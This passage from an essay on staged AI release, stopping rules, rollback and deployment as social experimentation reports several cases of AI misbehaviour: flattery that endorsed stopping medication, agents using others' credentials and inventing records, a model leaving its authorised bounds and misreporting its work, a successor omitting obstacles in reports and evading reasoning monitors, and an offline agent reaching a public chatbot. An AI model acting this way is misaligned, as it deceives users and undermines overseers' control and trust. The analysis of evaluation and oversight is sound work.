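Auditors still need a definite failure to look for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly addresses this by setting out four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That claim is specific enough for a single counterexample to refute it, though no sample can prove it.

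The calculation also assumes that the evaluators draw the sample themselves. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data.

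## Staged release, stopping rules and rollback

A monitor with the power to stop a release can do so faster if the firm has already agreed on what would justify stopping. Firms do this with gates, which are conditions a release must meet before it reaches more users or gains more permissions. A stopping rule specifies which results end a stage early. A rollback returns users to an earlier version or withdraws the system.

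Staged release also lets a firm compare the new version with the old one for a while. If the firm gives the new version to a random 1% of users, it can compare their results with those of the other 99% in the same week. This comparison ends when the last users switch.

### Writing a gate

Suppose the support desk's supplier offers a new version of the assistant, and the software can pick a version at random for each ticket. The desk could write its first gate like this.

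| Part of the gate | The desk's rule |
|---|---|
| Exposure | New version on a random 20% of tickets, about 400 a week |
| Minimum observation time | Four weeks of tickets, plus seven days to see whether the last customers write again |
| Measures | Share of tickets solved, and false refund promises found by reviewers who read every reply |
| Thresholds | Expand if the 95% interval rules out a fall of more than 3 points in the resolution rate. Go back if the whole interval is below zero, or as soon as reviewers confirm five false promises |
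| Who decides | The head of complaints, whom only the managing director can overrule, in writing |
| If the evidence is unclear | Stay at 20% for four more weeks, then go back unless the new version has passed |

The desk will often need the last row. After four weeks it has 1,600 tickets on the new version and 6,400 on the old one, so the 95% interval for the difference between them is about 2.5 points either way. If the two versions are equally good, the new one has a 65% chance of passing, a 2.5% chance of failing, and about a one-in-three chance of doing neither. Without a written rule, the person who most wants the release will probably decide what an unclear result means.

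Rolling back by default puts the burden of proof on the new version. This is sensible for an optional upgrade but a bad default for an update that fixes a security hole, because rolling back would restore a known vulnerability.

The minimum observation time applies only to expansion, and the desk can stop whenever a stopping rule applies. Good results on a quiet day may not hold during the monthly billing run, so the desk waits before expanding. If five customers have already received false promises, it has no reason to wait before stopping.

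This stage is too small to show that false promises are below the desk's limit of 1 per 1,000 replies. By the rule of three, even 1,600 clean replies would show only that the rate is below about 1.9 per 1,000. The limit of five cases is meant to catch a serious failure. Reviewers would find five or more cases only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 1 per 1,000, but 90% of the time if it were 5 per 1,000. The desk has to leave the stricter test to a later, larger stage.

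### What a small stage protects against

It seems obvious that testing on fewer people does less harm, but how much less depends on what happens after the alarm. Take a chatbot with 1 million conversations a day and a new version that doubles the rate of some harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000. To tell the two rates apart, the company needs enough conversations to expect this many cases at the old rate:

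(1.645 + 0.84 × √2)² ≈ 8

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when testing only for a rise. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, and the √2 is there because a doubled count varies more. Eight expected cases correspond to 80,000 conversations. The new version will cause about 16 cases in that many conversations, 8 more than the old one would have.

The company needs eight days to collect 80,000 conversations at 1% exposure and about two hours at full release. The excess harm before detection is the same in both cases because the number of conversations is the same. Total excess harm is greater at full release because withdrawing the version takes 24 hours, during which 100 times as many conversations are exposed.

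| Exposure | Time to detect | Excess harms before detection | Excess harms during rollback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 days | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 19 hours | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 100% | 2 hours | 8 | 100 | 108 |

The table assumes that the company sees each harm at once. More generally,

excess harms = 8 + 100 × e × (L + R)

where e is the share of conversations exposed, L is the number of days before a harm becomes visible, and R is the number of days the company takes to respond. Someone who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may not fall ill for two weeks. With L at 14 and R at 1, the total is 23 excess harms at 1% exposure and 1,508 at full release.

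Small stages protect mainly against slow responses and delayed harm. If harm were visible immediately and the company could withdraw a version within minutes, a 1% stage would prevent very little harm. Responses are usually slower, because someone has to check the alarm, find the person in charge and agree on what to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but it took the company about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

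The company can also use the formula to choose a stage. If it will accept 20 excess harms and expects L and R to add up to three days, e can be at most 12/300, or 4%.

A slow release prolongs harm when the new version is safer. If an update halves the harm rate from 2 to 1 in 10,000 in a system with 1 million interactions a day, each day at 1% exposure allows 99 harms that a full release would have prevented, or about 790 over eight days. Companies should therefore release fixes for known harms faster than new features.

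### Rare failures and unusual testers

Some harms are too rare for any early stage to detect. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10 million, the company needs 80 million conversations to detect the change, which takes 80 days at full release and about 22 years at 1%. A week at 1% would almost always miss such a harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves, which can expose failures that are rare or too dangerous to wait for. These audits have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Once an audit shows that a failure is possible, a gate can require a fix before release even if nobody knows how often the failure would occur.

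A random 1% of users is also a better first group than volunteers. People who sign up to test a chatbot early may enjoy quirks that would bother other users, so their approval is weak evidence that the chatbot is ready for general release.

For AI agents, a firm may want to stage permissions as well as users. A support desk could first let the assistant draft refunds, then issue refunds of up to $20 with staff approval, and then issue them alone. If the desk caps the last stage at 100 refunds a day, the assistant can wrongly pay out at most $2,000 a day, a limit that holds without any estimate of its error rate. Evidence from one stage carries over only partly to the next, because staff who approve refunds also correct mistakes, so the desk should count how often they refuse one.

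OpenAI staged permissions for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that a small group of testers would get stronger cybersecurity access first, and that OpenAI would then widen it through Daybreak, a programme for defensive use. This approach works well as a restriction but is a weak test of misuse, since a low rate of abuse among approved professionals is little evidence of what the public would do with the same access.

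### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release can pass every numerical check and still have to be withdrawn. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

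The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

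Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, which shows different versions to different users, people seemed to like the new model. The only warning came from expert testers who had talked with it. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

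OpenAI weighed good figures against a vague unease and went with the figures. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

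By then, users had published some alarming replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reports that ChatGPT had endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication and told another user they were a messenger from God. Such reports can't establish how many people the update harmed, but OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives ChatGPT's weekly users as 500 million. If the update had led just one in a million of them to abandon a treatment they needed, 500 people would have done so.

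An A/B test normally assigns users at random, which avoids selection bias. OpenAI's test seems to have measured correctly whether people liked the new version, and flattery was probably part of what they liked. But randomisation makes a comparison reliable only for the outcomes someone records, and nobody recorded whether the model agreed with bad ideas. A test with ten times as many users and the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

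The missing measure of sycophancy was easy to find. Georgetown Law points to public datasets for testing whether a model goes along with a user's mistaken opinion. The slower effects on people would have been harder to measure. OpenAI's first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, but a person may need weeks to discover that constant agreement has led to a bad decision.

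OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an opt-in test phase, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

That last promise is a rule for unclear evidence, and it would have held back the April update. It is hard to apply as written because experienced testers will dislike something about most releases. A firm could make it workable by delaying a release when two testers independently raise the same concern, until someone has measured the problem. At first, outsiders had little way to check OpenAI's promises. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not published technical details of its fixes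 or arranged independent verification.

### Three faults in Claude

Many GPT-4o users could recognise the flattery. Faults that affect a few requests at irregular times are harder to identify, as Anthropic found in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's replies to three overlapping faults in the computers and software that run the models.

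| Fault | Start | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse replies from Sonnet 4 | Fix began on 4 September and reached the last platform by 18 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word | Rolled back from 4 September, one model at a time |

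The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how its servers shared their load, and in the worst hour two days later the fault affected 16% of them, though nobody had decided to expand exposure. A gate that applies only to new models can't prevent this, so changes to servers and settings need gates too.

Anthropic released changes to small "canary" groups first, and it ran benchmarks and spot checks. Its evaluations were too noisy to pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but these complaints looked like ordinary variation. They also contradicted one another, because the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms and many users noticed nothing. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.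 When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

An average can strongly dilute such a fault, as an invented example shows. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of normal replies and 4% of misrouted ones, and 0.8% of requests are misrouted. The overall share rises from 2% to 2.016%. By the sample-size formula in the section on preparing a launch, detecting that rise takes about 6 million rated replies. If the company records which group of servers handled each request, it would know where to look for the cause and would need only about 384 rated replies from the faulty group to detect the fault. It would collect those within about 48,000 rated replies overall.

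Anthropic has developed more sensitive quality evaluations and now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This should help with faults that appear after a release has passed its checks. The evaluations still have to test each platform and server type separately, or the averages will hide the same kind of fault again.

The repairs also took time. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed a fix for each fault. According to the postmortem, the routing fix had fully reached Anthropic's own platform and Google's by 16 September, and Amazon's by 18 September. Because an announcement can come several days before a fix reaches everyone, a designated monitor should keep a case open until measurements show that no users still receive the faulty version.

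Anthropic responded to unclear evidence more cautiously than OpenAI did in April. Its engineers suspected that the compiler bug also affected Sonnet 4, and they rolled back the change even though they could not reproduce the bug there after a long investigation. Anthropic also had less to lose by being cautious. It lost a little computing efficiency, while OpenAI would have had to give up an update that users appeared to like.

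### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a choice closer to the one it had made with GPT-4o. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Some of the details come from a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name.

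Mint reports that the model had also improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. An agent that keeps going is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should ask for permission. Users in an A/B test might well have preferred this model, as they had preferred the flattering GPT-4o. This time OpenAI had measures of the behaviour that worried it and based its decision on them, just before its annual developer conference.

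The release gate worked, but outsiders can't tell exactly what it required. OpenAI has not said which scores would have been good enough or whether it set them before seeing the results. If the gate only compared the new model with the previous one, small declines could add up over many releases. A company that dismisses a 2% decline each time will have accepted a decline of about 18% after ten releases, so it should also compare each model with a fixed standard.

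OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, after a substantial but not ruinous delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a gap of nearly two months and says that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

It is less clear that the new model fixed the old one's faults. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That is close to one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The new version may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare them because it did not publish GPT-6.1's scores. A company that stops a release should publish the failed results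 when it releases the replacement. Otherwise, it could lower its standards for release without anyone noticing.

Such gates also depend on models behaving in tests as they do in use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading as this continues. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. For now, test scores seem useful for ranking models but unreliable for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

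### When rollback does not work

Gates matter more when a developer can't undo a release. The clearest case is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The developer could first run the model as a hosted service for some months, but this would show how the model behaves with safeguards that anyone who downloads the weights can remove. The developer therefore needs to test the model separately without safeguards before deciding whether to publish the weights.

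People can also come to depend on a particular version of a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a companion. Within days, OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers. This was a replacement, not a rollback, but a company that had to withdraw such a model for safety reasons would face the same reaction, and possibly distress among its users.

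Users who lose the system may be worse off for a time than if they had never had it, as in an outage. If the harm is not urgent, a company can give notice and withdraw the system gradually, choosing at random who loses it first. Users who still have the system serve as a comparison, so the company can see whether withdrawal itself does harm and slow down if it does. If the fault is dangerous, the company would have to withdraw the system at once and accept the disruption.

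Even a fast rollback only stops new harm. It can't restore the health of someone who gave up a treatment or retrieve data an agent has sent to strangers. After the GPT-4o rollback, Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users that they had received replies the company considered a safety concern. A firm should decide before launch whom it would notify and how it would find them. If the support desk logs the version behind each reply, it can identify the tickets a faulty version answered, have reviewers find the false promises, and honour them. Without that log, it would have to search every ticket or wait for complaints.

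Finally, there may be no safe version to return to. Georgetown Law notes that sycophancy was a problem across the industry both before and after the April update, so the rollback could only restore the earlier level. Old software can also depend on forgotten protections. A workaround from December 2024 hid Anthropic's compiler bug for months. The bug began to affect users after engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

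When a firm rolls back its first AI system, it returns to the old way of working, which decays once people stop using it. A holdout helps preserve it because some agents keep working without the assistant and someone has to maintain their tools. The desk can also rehearse a rollback by switching the assistant off for a day and timing the return to normal service. If that takes three days instead of the planned few hours, R in the formula is larger than the desk assumed, and the desk should make the next stage smaller.

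## Whether deployment can count as an experiment

A support desk that releases a system in stages, measures the results and can reverse the release is running something close to a trial. Some philosophers and sociologists go further and call the release of any untried technology an experiment on society. If they are right, we ought to learn something from a release, and the company behind it has duties to the people who take part.

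### Society as a laboratory

The idea has a long history in engineering ethics. Martin and Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, treats engineering as social experimentation because engineers cannot fully predict the risks of what they build. It proposes that engineers get informed consent from the people affected.

Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, start from the idea that society tolerates failed experiments because a laboratory keeps their effects small or reversible. When engineers can learn how something behaves only by putting it to use, the public suffers the consequences of their errors. In 1975, for example, a candle used to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States. A major safety study from the year before had not considered that a cable fire could start a major accident. Later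 tests that took the risk from candles into account found deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

Krohn and Weyer call a risky change an experiment only if there are hypotheses about what will happen, a situation that can test them, and an organised research process. Without an organised research process, they prefer the term "hazardous evolutionary changes". Their definition is still generous, because different parties can meet different requirements. In 1957, the German company Boehringer warned other herbicide makers about dioxin, a poisonous by-product, and told them how to reduce it. Dow, an American manufacturer, filed the letter and forgot it. A legal brief later claimed that Dow had not researched the long-term effects of exposure, but Krohn and Weyer answer that the exposure was itself the research. By that standard, a chatbot release might count as an experiment even if the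 developer has the conversations, hospitals have the patients and academics have the hypotheses.

### Sixteen conditions

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass met this definition, unlike a bridge of a familiar design. He begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change it but doesn't know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it and it is hard to change. This problem is more severe in AI monitoring, since a company can lose its comparison group on the day of launch.

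Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually and correcting it along the way. According to a project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, supporters and opponents of a technology tend to treat its introduction as a one-off decision. Gates between stages turn it into a series of decisions. Van de Poel derives 16 conditions for doing this acceptably from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. The table applies these conditions to a general chatbot that a company releases worldwide within days.

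| Condition | Does the chatbot satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks | Partly. Companies test first, but simulation and small trials could often tell them more |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly. Companies can study replies but seldom learn what happens to users |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights |
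| 4. Containment of risks | Weakly. Filters block some replies, but the effects spread beyond users |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | No, if everyone gets it within days |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Less and less as people come to rely on it |
| 7. No damage to resilience | Unknown. Skills and older procedures may decay |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Yes |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly. Developers, deployers and regulators each cover a part |
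| 10. Informed subjects | Partly. Users know it is a chatbot but seldom know what the company is testing |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | No in the US and EU, where a general chatbot needs no public approval before release |
| 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment | Weakly, through ratings and complaints |
| 13. Freedom to withdraw | Yes for most users, no for people whose employer, school or doctor uses it |
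| 14. Protection of vulnerable people | Partly, through age limits and safeguards for users in crisis |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Unknown, because few companies publish outcomes by group |
| 16. Reversible harm or compensation | Weakly. An injured user may have to sue |

Van de Poel treats each condition as a moral obligation that stronger reasons can override, so counting the unmet ones proves little. It is more useful to ask what meeting each one would require. A company can meet the fifth condition on its own by releasing the system in stages. This also makes the third condition, the ability to stop, more valuable, because fewer people are harmed before a shutdown. The company can't meet the eleventh on its own, because no public body has the job of approving deployments.

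Van de Poel's eighth condition is too easy to meet. He asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit because nobody can yet weigh benefits against unknown risks. That makes sense at launch, but almost any popular product would meet this standard, and a company shouldn't still be relying on expectation after two years of use. He says, though, that the conditions may need revision as a technology's effects become clearer.

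### The case for learning by release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, studies how people use it, and improves the safeguards for the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI will advance through a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had earlier said that real-world deployment taught it things about misuse that it could not have learned otherwise. Krohn and Weyer, writing long before chatbots, would agree on this point, because they thought that laboratory tests and controlled field trials could not cover every relevant factor broadly enough or for long enough.

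OpenAI also argues, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and introduce regulation. *Our approach to AI safety* adds that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say, and that people contribute more once they have used the tools themselves.

The best evidence for the first argument came in July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. But the users were a small, observed group inside the company, and OpenAI could stop them. The episode therefore supports containment and gradual scaling more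 strongly than it supports giving the public each new model. Even internal use is not always contained, as the attack on Hugging Face in the same month showed.

Iterative deployment means giving the public one version after another, which a company can do without ever keeping a comparison group. It is different from staged release, though the two are easy to confuse. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, points out that OpenAI's post on safety and alignment did not mention staged deployment.

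Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. This condition seems to be the main weakness of OpenAI's argument. If the next model differs greatly from the last, experience with the last is a weaker guide to it, and the company calls such insights "useful but not definitive". The argument about adaptation also depends on speed. New models arrive faster than trials finish, so society may still be studying one model after several more have been released.

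Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the company's post described the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. The post presented it as the outsized caution of people who expected AI to advance in one sudden jump. Brundage replied that releasing the model incrementally and sharing lessons at each step was iterative deployment. He feared that OpenAI would now keep shipping unless it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against that fear, since the company acted on disappointing test results before any public harm. The decision doesn't settle where the burden of proof lies, because OpenAI hasn't published the standard that the model failed.

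### What a release needs to be an experiment

Van de Poel expects society to learn from new technology by trial and error, without formal hypotheses. In that loose sense, anyone who releases a product and watches what happens is experimenting. To find out what the product caused, they also need a hypothesis, a comparison, a planned measurement, and a result that could stop the release.

Two police programmes in Chicago lacked most of these. From 2012 to 2019, the police scored people with recent arrests on their risk of committing or suffering gun violence, and visited some who scored high. An evaluation of the 2013 pilot found no sign that it had reduced gun violence, but the police then used four more versions, which nobody evaluated. In 2018 the city also signed a $33 million contract for sensors that detect gunshots, and it kept them until 2024.

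| Deployment | Hypothesis | Comparison | Planned measurement | Result that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago risk scores | Never stated clearly | In the pilot | In the pilot | Apparently none, since the programme outlived a poor result |
| Chicago gunshot sensors | Never stated clearly | None planned | None agreed in advance | None agreed in advance |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users will like it (implied) | Old version, in a small A/B test | User approval, but not flattery | Low approval or a failed safety test |

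When a deployment has no stated hypothesis, supporters and critics can both claim that the same result proves them right. Chicago's inspector general found that police responses to 50,176 gunshot-sensor alerts turned up evidence of a gun offence in 9.1% of cases. Supporters can say that the sensors led police to almost 4,600 incidents, while critics can say that they sent officers, who expected gunfire, on more than 45,000 fruitless trips. If the city had predicted a fall in shootings, or a minimum share of useful alerts, it could have checked the results against that prediction. It would also have been clear that a drug arrest by an officer answering an alert didn't count as a success.

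The sociologist Brian Wynne raised a related objection to calling accidents experiments. He argued that accidents often test assumptions that experts never stated or even noticed, so nobody learns when those assumptions fail. Krohn and Weyer reply that experts know some of these assumptions, which are hidden only from the public. With AI, too, an assumption may go unnoticed by experts or be known to them and hidden from the public. OpenAI's researchers were already studying problems related to flattery in April 2025, but the launch tests did not cover flattery.

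If no result could stop a release, testing it only causes delay. Suppose that each quarter at full release, a new feature would bring 100 units of benefit if it works and do 200 units of harm if it doesn't. A company that gives the feature to a random 10% of users for the first quarter can find out whether it works, while one that releases it to everyone at once has no comparison group and never finds out. The table shows the expected net benefit over four quarters.

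| Plan | 20% chance that it is harmful | 1% chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 160 | 388 |
| Test on 10%, then follow the result | 244 | 307 |
| Test on 10%, then release regardless | 124 | 301 |

Testing is worthwhile in this example once the chance of harm exceeds about 10%, but only if the company acts on the result. The third plan is the worst in both columns. A company can use its record of earlier small changes to estimate the chance that a new one will cause harm. It has much less evidence about a new kind of model, for which the case for testing is also strongest.

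Even a release with all four parts has an unstable treatment, because the company keeps updating the chatbot and, with interference, a person's treatment also includes what everyone else does with it. A pupil who never opens the chatbot may still get harder homework because classmates use it. The company can instead evaluate the policy of giving a population whatever version it currently offers. The effect of that policy is a reasonable estimand, but an estimate of it goes out of date as the chatbot and people's use of it change.

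No one controls an AI deployment and its users from outside. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) contrasts such a setting with traditional experiments, in which the experimenter intervenes from outside the system, and concludes that it involves a different kind of experiment. A chatbot company can control who gets a version far better than it can control what people do with it.

### Consent and review

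Medical researchers normally need approval from an ethics committee before they experiment on people, and the subjects can refuse. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that generative AI has no such check. She traces the problem partly to software developers' habit of "continual beta", in which a product is never finished and its maker observes the users in real time. She also criticizes much regulation for making individuals responsible for AI safety even though they are the subjects of someone else's experiment.

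The objection is strongest where people cannot leave. Chicago's police scored people without asking for their consent. The gunshot sensors covered the 12 districts with the highest proportions of Black and Hispanic residents, so the extra police visits fell on communities that already had reason to distrust the police. A similar scoring programme in Los Angeles added a point for each police contact, so the score partly measured the police attention that it attracted. One officer described waiting two weeks and then stopping the same man again for another point.

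Critics of AI companies often compare AI deployment with medicine. A contributor to The Hill imagined a drug company that sold a drug with known safety problems and promised to fix them through iterative deployment. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) makes the same contrast between the iPhone, which Apple simply launched, and a new cancer drug, which would have needed a decade of trials. The comparison is fair about burdens of proof but less useful as a model for procedure. The chatbot being tested would no longer exist by the end of a ten-year trial, and a company can correct some software faults overnight.

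Individual consent is also impractical for many technologies. Van de Poel points out that a company often can't identify everyone whom its product will affect, and that nobody can describe unknown risks to them. Even if the company could ask everyone, any one person could veto the technology. If it affects 10,000 people and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 22,000. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests, but van de Poel doubts that a majority vote in such a group is still informed consent. He prefers public approval, with a right to withdraw and protection for the vulnerable so that the majority can't sacrifice a few people.

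Companies can reply that ordinary product changes need no ethics board, and for most changes they are right. A committee that had to approve each of the hundreds of small edits a firm makes to its assistant's instructions would soon approve them without reading them. Review rules can also discourage measurement. If the support desk gives all 2,000 of its weekly tickets to a new version, most people would call that a business decision. If it gives a random 1,000 to the new version and compares the results, that looks like an experiment on customers, although it exposes half as many and learns more. American rules on human subjects draw a similar distinction, because they define research as systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, which excludes a firm that never measures anything.

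It would make more sense to require outside approval whenever a deployment could plausibly cause serious harm and the people affected can't refuse, whether or not anyone randomises. The police programmes would have needed approval, but a new layout for the support desk's menu would not.

Withholding a benefit also does harm. In the column with a 1% chance of harm, testing yields about 80 units less than immediate release. If a robotaxi prevents injuries, delaying it means more people end up in hospital. This argument holds for tested benefits, but companies often make it about benefits they only expect. METR's first developer study shows how wrong such expectations can be.

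### AI in schools

Schools are the hard case because pupils have to attend, can't legally consent for themselves, and may not show any damage for years. The possible benefits are also large, and overworked teachers have good reasons to want help. *Beta Testing Childhood* (Lee, 2026) criticises the American and British governments for acting ahead of the evidence. A US executive order of April 2025 promoted AI in education from the earliest stages, and the UK's education department was investing millions in classroom AI while describing the evidence on child development as "limited" and "emerging". According to Lee, neither government commissioned an assessment of how AI affects children's developing brains. OpenAI required its users to be at least 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, but this doesn't stop a school from buying another product for seven-year-olds.

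Bastani and colleagues had already shown the value of a control group. In their trial, as Lee describes it, nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The students with unrestricted GPT-4 did substantially better during practice, but once they lost access, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Those with the hint-giving tutor did no worse than students without AI.

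A school that looked only at practice scores would have called unrestricted GPT-4 a success. In the notation from the discussion of outages, practice scores measure Y(1) − Y(0), and the final test measures Y(outage) − Y(0), the difference between losing the system and never having had it. The second quantity is the main outcome for a school that wants its pupils to do mathematics unaided, though it is mostly a side issue for a support desk.

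The 17% figure describes GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and nobody should apply it to a current tutor. Newer models could do even more of a pupil's thinking, or they could teach better, and we can't tell which from the old trial. A finding of "no worse" also doesn't prove that a tutor is harmless, since a trial can miss a small loss.

More recent evidence comes from different kinds of study, and little of it covers young children. In the Sierra Leone trial described earlier, an AI learning tool raised maths results. This doesn't contradict the result of Bastani's trial, because the tool, the pupils and the alternatives open to them were all different. Lee also cites a 2025 review by Pergantis and colleagues, which found that chatbots can improve working memory and related abilities. The improvements were mostly in older students, adults and particular groups such as children with ADHD, in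 well-controlled settings.

Lee fears that the harm would be greater for a seven-year-old, whose working memory and self-control are still developing. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Lee's closest parallel is a study of 667 children, which estimated that school closures during the pandemic set them back 11 to 12 months in these abilities. Closures also took away teachers, friends and routine, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a chatbot in a classroom with a teacher present.

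A government could get direct evidence without a ban, by introducing the tool in a random order of schools and testing pupils without AI at the end of the year. The number of schools needed in each group is

schools = 2 × 7.84 × V / d²

where d is the effect to detect, in standard deviations, and V is the variance of a school's average score. Suppose 100 pupils in each school take the test and 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 63 schools in each group. If earlier test results explain three-quarters of the variation between schools and half of the variation within them, 17 are enough. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take 66. A national education department has thousands of schools, so a shortage of them is a poor excuse for having no comparison.

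The department could also satisfy more of van de Poel's conditions than a chatbot company can. An elected body could approve the plan, parents could opt out, and the youngest pupils could wait until there were results from older ones. The department could agree beforehand to pause if unaided scores fell by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The last schools to get the tool would go without it for an extra year, and it may or may not help, but the version they got would be better tested.

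Pupils in the waiting schools would still have chatbots at home. The trial would therefore measure what the school's tool adds to the AI that children already use, which is the question the department has to decide. It would not measure the effect of chatbots on children in general. A one-year delay also cannot show the effect of nine years' use on a child who starts at seven. The department could keep testing both groups after the waiting schools get the tool, but it would then be comparing pupils who started a year apart.
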